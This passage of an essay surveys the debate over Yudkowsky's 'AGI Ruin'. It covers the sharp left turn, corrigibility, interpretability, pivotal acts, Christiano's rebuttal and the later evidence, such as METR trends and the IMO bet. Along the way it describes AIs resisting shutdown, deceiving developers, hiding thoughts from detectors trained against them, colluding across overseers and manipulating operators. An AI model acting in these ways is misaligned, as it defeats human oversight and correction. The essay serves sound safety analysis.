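The next step, which Yudkowsky called his central result, is that once an AI's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training, they generalize further than its alignment. Training can correct a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but a wrong goal that happens to produce good behavior during training causes no errors to correct. He also thought that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training tends to find, and that alignment has no such core.

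Nate Soares developed this point in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), and called the moment when it happens the "sharp left turn." He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, and answers moral questions well, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. It still thinks accurately, because what it learned about doing so applies everywhere, but it stops accepting shutdown, which now gets in the way of whatever it is trying to do.

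*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) explains why abilities might carry over so well. Humans produce ideas, keep the ones that make sense and build on them, and this process works as well for modern biotechnology as it did for seventeenth-century physics. The process also creates its own distribution shift. Hormonal birth control, for example, wasn't an option for early humans and appeared only because their descendants had learned so much. The essay defends this part of the argument but calls evolution a poor analogy for training an AI.

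Commenters on Soares's post had similar doubts. One noted that evolution selects behavior directly, while some AI systems learn a picture of the world, a goal and a plan separately, which should make good behavior carry over better, though not well enough to solve the problem. Another asked why an AI should learn to pursue goals relentlessly at about the same time as it learns to do superhuman science. Matter and energy are fundamentally equivalent, yet people learned to harness enormous amounts of energy without learning to create large amounts of matter. An AI might similarly become very useful long before it became a determined opponent, in which case people could use it for alignment research first.

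Soares said in advance that a technical understanding of intelligence might reassure him, as might AI passing certain levels of capability without a left turn, though he couldn't specify the levels. Good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him. He admitted that skeptics would probably stay skeptical until it was too late, because most of the warning evidence he expected had already appeared, which makes his claim hard to test before the event it predicts.

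One response is to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that people can always correct, so that its goals don't need to be perfect. Yudkowsky thought corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals at all, since an AI sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it has been switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to write a consistent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it. Yudkowsky compared training for corrigibility to teaching a system all of arithmetic except that 222 + 222 must equal 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems but would probably fail on new ones.

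The alternative is an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so nobody needs to stop it. Yudkowsky considered this even harder, because human values are too complicated to get right the first time. He thought some people stayed hopeful by switching between the two approaches whenever they encountered a problem with one.

### Reading minds and setting guards

Researchers might instead catch a bad AI by looking inside it, an approach called interpretability, but in 2022 they could say very little about what a large network was computing. Yudkowsky argued that even successful interpretability would not be enough. If a laboratory found that its moderately dangerous model was planning to kill people and decided not to run it, the laboratory still wouldn't know how to build a strong model without such a plan, and a less careful competitor might catch up two years later.

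Using the discovery in training can backfire, because penalizing every thought that a detector flags produces fewer bad thoughts but more that the detector misses. The model that defeated Dingeto's readout after training shows that such concealment is possible.

Checking the AI's plans would also be difficult, because people would need the AI to find plans that they couldn't, and those plans would work partly through facts they didn't know. Yudkowsky concluded that any plan people could fully check would be too weak to save the world. People couldn't rely on what the AI said either, since it could choose its words to mislead them, and its actual thoughts might not translate into human concepts.

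He was equally doubtful about having AIs check one another. In his example, one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples. The developers ask the first to inspect the second's designs. If each can verify the other's commitments, the second can offer the first half the universe in return for approval, and both do better than they would by serving humanity. People can't join the bargain because they can't read the AIs' code well enough to know which promises are binding.

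Yudkowsky thought confining an AI would fail because somebody has to talk to it. An engineer from the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out. People understand their own minds about as poorly as that engineer would understand the machine, so a superintelligence might manipulate its operators in ways they wouldn't recognize even while watching.

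### What the conclusion depends on

Even if many of these points are wrong, AGI could still kill everyone. An AI trained on human ratings could end up with a different goal even if the raters never made mistakes. If abilities grew slowly, some problems could still appear for the first time in a system so dangerous that its failure would be catastrophic. And even if interpretability worked perfectly, a careless developer could ignore it.

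Other points matter much more to the argument. If people could recover from a failed first try, they could learn from it as engineers usually do. If the world could stop AI development for as long as necessary, nobody would have to attempt a pivotal act. And if good behavior in weaker systems normally carried over to stronger ones, most of the technical objections would be much weaker.

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on all of these escape routes being closed. Someone 90 percent sure of each of five independent claims should be only 59 percent sure that all five are true, and in April he had warned others about stacking assumptions like this. His claims aren't independent, however, because many rest on the idea that a much stronger mind will find options that weaker ones have missed. If that idea is right, those claims are likely to be true together.

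### How DeepMind's researchers rated it

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team reviewed the list in August 2022. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports that they largely agreed that AI ability isn't limited to the human level, that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training an AI on a goal doesn't give it that goal, and that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals.

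They disagreed with "AGI Ruin" most about the pivotal act. They thought the period of danger had to end somehow, but not through a single drastic action by a small group. One suggested using an AGI instead to help people adopt stronger restrictions or explain the risks. They disagreed among themselves about whether the world can cooperate to avoid AGI, whether abilities outrun alignment, and whether people can check a plan powerful enough to save the world. One objected that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Another asked why developers should rely on good behavior carrying over to dangerous situations when they could train for it there.

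The team noticed a flaw in its survey. People often accepted a statement but not the degree of danger Yudkowsky drew from it, and the ratings didn't separate the two. Eight volunteers also can't represent all of DeepMind. Still, they accepted much of his account of the problem and disagreed mainly about possible solutions. In a later note, the survey's organizer thought the ratings probably still held or had moved somewhat toward disagreement, and found that language models at the time showed surprisingly little goal-directed behavior for their level of ability.

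### Who could have written it

The last seven points are about people. Yudkowsky wrote that most safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise, and that nobody had a workable plan. He also said he had worked out the dangers without anyone prompting him. He argued that reading the list couldn't make someone a core alignment researcher, because such a researcher would have to be able to write it from scratch. Nobody else had written it, and he took this as a sign that only one person could.

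Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, replied that each core technical idea in the post had already appeared in writing by him, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant. He went through the points and cited earlier texts. He added that every overview has to leave things out, and that many of Yudkowsky's points were rebuttals of particular bad plans, which nobody had a reason to rebut in advance.

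Another reader thought Hubinger had missed the complaint, which was that nobody else was finding new items for the list. Hubinger then named five new ones. One was that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to its training process, even with perfect tools for inspecting the model, because a deceptive model might use cryptography to hide its deception. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn them into a separate post, but said his own list was an attempt to cover more central difficulties.

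One of the DeepMind respondents said they had often written down the arguments on the list that they agreed with, and doubted that collecting them was useful except to shock people into action. Christiano also rejected the test. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he pointed out that the ELK report, published six months earlier, describes at least ten difficulties of the same kind and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of these are also on Yudkowsky's list, and he thought the others were, if anything, more important. These replies show that other people could find and explain such problems, but not that they would have noticed them without Yudkowsky, whose work both Hubinger and Christiano had known for years.

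## Christiano's reply, the wider debate, and the evidence since

Paul Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" on June 19, 2022, two weeks after it appeared. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of which he stated without argument. A reader who returned to it later thought most people working on alignment were closer to Christiano where he and Yudkowsky differ.

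Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup that people could do little to resist. He thought there might be no clear warning, and that experts might still be arguing about the danger when it was already serious. Once AI had a large effect on the world, he expected it to transform the world beyond recognition within years, and possibly months.

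He accepted much of the technical case too. He agreed that no existing plan for aligning AI was likely to work without a lot of revision, that an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice, and that there is probably no reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize. He also agreed that companies can sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time.

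Christiano's general complaint was that Yudkowsky raised good considerations but drew much stronger conclusions than his arguments supported. In 2023, a critical reviewer traced their differences to disagreements about how suddenly AI will improve, whether current methods can lead to aligned AI, and what kind of argument should persuade anyone.

### Learning before the first critical try

Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant that people can't learn anything from earlier failures. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, and standards for interpretability that they couldn't yet meet. He thought the harder problem was institutional, because a company can ignore such work and build AGI anyway.

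The accusation isn't quite fair to "AGI Ruin," where Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems but denies that they can learn enough. Commenting on the 2023 review, he said that working out the answer would be impossibly hard even with some safe attempts on weaker AI. He also objected to the reviewer's claim that he hoped to solve alignment on paper. He wanted humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before trying again.

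They disagreed more sharply about deception. Yudkowsky had argued that many problems will appear only after AIs start deceiving their developers. Christiano replied that this barely changes the odds of survival, because failing to solve deception would be fatal whatever the later problems are, and solving it would let people study them. His reply assumes that people can tell a real solution from training that has only made the AI better at hiding its deception.

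The experiments by Cywiński and colleagues and by Dingeto, on models that hide what they know, support Christiano's claim that people can study deception in advance. But the researchers set up the concealment themselves, so the results do little to answer Yudkowsky's worry that a fix will stop working on a much more capable AI with its own reasons to deceive.

### Steps or a leap

Much of "AGI Ruin" depends on a large gap between the AI that developers train safely and the one that could take over. Christiano didn't think foreseeable ways of building AI would require such a gap, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities while it waited for a chance to take over, because training constantly rewards impressive results and so selects against systems that hold back. In his view, before any AI could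 design molecular machines, another would have done something slightly less impressive.

The reviewer answered that an AI trained mostly in a field with plenty of data could still fail on purpose in a field with little data. Another commenter accepted that intelligence might rise gradually, but thought the dangerous change was the AI's switch from cooperation to betrayal, which wouldn't come until it was confident of winning. Christiano's point about gradual training doesn't deal with this objection.

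He also thought Yudkowsky relied too heavily on evolution as an analogy, since developers can deliberately shape what they train. Animal breeding seemed to him a better one. If people had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he expected them to be both, at least across the current range of human behavior, though he called this conclusion tentative. The reviewer suggested that people might learn to game the breeders' tests.

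In their conversations in late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who wants faster cheetahs. The investor would copy falcons and ignore humans, because intelligence doesn't make a species fast until the species has a great deal of it. He thought AI investors might overlook the approach that comes to dominate in the same way. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science, whereas developers select for useful work. He expected many people to be working already on any approach that might be worth a lot of money, which usually makes progress steady.

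Even smooth progress can bring an unpleasant surprise. Christiano had earlier suggested a model in which AI's level, *x*, grows at a rate proportional to its square: d*x*/d*t* = *ax*². The curve has no jumps, but from any level *x* it reaches infinity after a time of 1/(*ax*). The reviewer proposed adding a second curve for AI designed to improve itself, which starts lower and later overtakes the first. If *a* is ten times larger for the second curve, an explosion that seemed ten years away is only one year away once the curves cross, even though *x* doesn't jump.

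The record so far looks more like Christiano's picture. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. This growth is steady, but it doesn't rule out a jump once AI does research without people.

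It is also very fast, since doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, and gradual progress helps people only if they have time to respond to each step. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of a singularity, or runaway technological change, at about 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. A commenter warned him that a shorter timeline should make him considerably more worried, because governments would have less time to prepare and interpretability would have less time to mature.

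### AI as a researcher

Christiano expected AI to help with research well before it could overpower people. He thought self-improvement would look like ordinary research and development, with AI gradually doing more of it. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He granted that this wouldn't remove the problem, but it gave reason to doubt that an AI would improve itself to a lethal level before it had been much use to anyone.

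The order of events has strongly favored him, since AI now does a good deal of research and hasn't overpowered anyone. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization. But AI's help with research speeds up work on stronger AI at least as much as it speeds up alignment.

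The best evidence on alignment itself is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in August 2026. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is close to what Christiano predicted. However, the agents had a score to improve, and Yudkowsky worries most about failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

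Christiano retracted his claim that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world. He conceded that he had been wrong after Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind who agreed with almost the whole list, commented that making human contributions obsolete was a very high bar. Christiano still thought that AI might contribute a great deal compared with people, but that people would probably still have something to add while AI remained worse than them in many ways.

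### Checking and producing

If AI is going to do alignment research, someone has to judge whether the research is any good. Yudkowsky thought that people couldn't check a plan powerful enough to save the world. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in almost every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it.

People could also use AIs as critics. Yudkowsky expected AIs to conspire against their human judges, but Christiano didn't want to depend on the critics' loyalty. Developers could train them to compete, and keep searching until they found one that raised compelling objections to the others' proposals. Yudkowsky doubted that such games would work with AIs that could manipulate the judges. Christiano thought AI would more likely become superhuman at research before it became superhuman at manipulation, since developers would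 train it mainly for research and give it research tools.

The reviewer was also skeptical that people could check a long argument by examining small pieces of it. This works for a formal proof, where each step follows fixed rules. But a complicated informal argument may require readers to learn a new way of thinking, which they can't do by reading only a small piece.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE*, published in August 2026, by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent 95 percent of the time, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. They scored near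 chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

This is moderate evidence against Christiano's claim, at least for research that has no simple score. The agents in Chen's experiment could produce better methods than experienced researchers when they had a measurement of what worked, but models choosing between proposals have no such measurement. Still, picking the more promising of two proposals is partly forecasting, which is harder than checking a finished result. People also did much better than chance, so the test doesn't show that human judges would be helpless.

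### Against pivotal acts

Christiano thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. Aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, for example by advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the risk. It could also take up what he called "free energy," the unexploited opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He argued that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers by force could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

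Andrew Critch had attacked the same idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in April 2022. He argued that even planning to shut down every rival by force does damage. A laboratory with such a plan would have to hire people willing to sabotage other companies, and these employees would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and eventually with each other. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety, and so race harder and take more risks.

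Critch agreed that a safe AGI is not enough if others can still build unsafe ones. But he thought it was a fallacy to conclude that the first laboratory must stop them itself. The laboratory would develop surprising abilities on the way to AGI, and it could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. Critch even favored having some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers weren't the ones planning to build it. A commenter answered that people who favor pivotal acts have considered the outsiders but don't expect to persuade them.

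In June, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* described a less drastic way to reach the same goal. Several states and companies could each build part of an "immune system" for AI, with devices that disable any machine running a rogue AI and with much better computer security. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague.

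Another commenter doubted that well-behaved AI could use up all the free energy. People might never let their own AI take over the security of their nuclear weapons, or release self-copying machines across national borders to defend against hostile ones, but a rogue AI wouldn't hesitate to do either. A defender of pivotal acts argued in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that no one can tell from a general rule, such as the rule that heroism never makes a big difference, whether this situation is an exception.

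Burning GPUs was only an illustration, but the critics' objections apply to any plan on that scale. Christiano also argued that ordinary political influence would need unusual success, but that its chance of working was higher than the chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving. MIRI's later turn to policy brings it closer to Christiano on this point.

### How far to trust Yudkowsky

Because much of "AGI Ruin" rests on intuition, readers had to decide how much weight to give Yudkowsky's judgment. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, addressed this question in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He had started writing the post after "Death With Dignity," which frightened many people although it offered few new arguments.

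Garfinkel collected past predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. Two years later he thought that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power making a breakthrough in a basement. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of data and computing power. Christiano added Yudkowsky's prediction that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, which they later found.

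Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected strongly to the method. He argued that people with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim, and that anyone who breaks new ground will get things wrong. He thought that deference should mainly help people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that few people had done better than Yudkowsky by that measure. As evidence, he cited the long list of agreements in Christiano's post.

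Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion about how much people should defer. He still saw a bias toward dramatic predictions, and he pointed out that most of his readers already took AI risk seriously. They needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 percent or 99 percent. A record of predictions that both sides had made in advance would help answer that question, whereas originality and a selection of someone's worst forecasts are little help.

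### The Olympiad bet

Christiano had been asking for such predictions since 2021. He offered to bet on almost anything in AI, but Yudkowsky considered most of the future unpredictable and had trouble naming an event about which Christiano's view implied a strong prediction. When Yudkowsky cited a program that had learned Atari games from unusually little play as a jump in progress, Christiano thought it fit the existing trend. He guessed that it was perhaps a fourfold improvement, after gains of about twofold and fourfold in earlier years.

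They did find one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In February 2022, Christiano recorded the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4 percent.

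Under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, Christiano explained what would make him concede. The AI had to solve enough of the 2025 problems, with no partial credit, and take no more than 4.5 hours for each day's problems. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred full attempts and report the best.

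In July 2025, two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's experimental model also scored 35 and produced no solution to the sixth problem, according to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked without tools or internet access. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and Christiano confirmed the result.

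Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so he earned one bit of credit, the same unit he used for dignity. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84. One bit is a small amount of evidence, and both men had thought a gold unlikely. A commenter who put it at 30 percent did better than both.

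The year's problems also happened to suit AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that five of them were easy or medium by the contest's standards, and that existing models had already solved problems as difficult as those. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and neither system solved it. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck when he raised his estimate for a gold above his estimate for the hardest problem. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since each system had a single submission and left no logical gaps in its five proofs.

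He had said in advance that a gold would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is steady in crowded fields, because few people had worked on getting AI to prove theorems. The result counts more against his forecast of when AI would reach this level than against his belief that it would get there gradually. A year before the gold, Google DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems and reached the silver standard, but they had needed two to three days.
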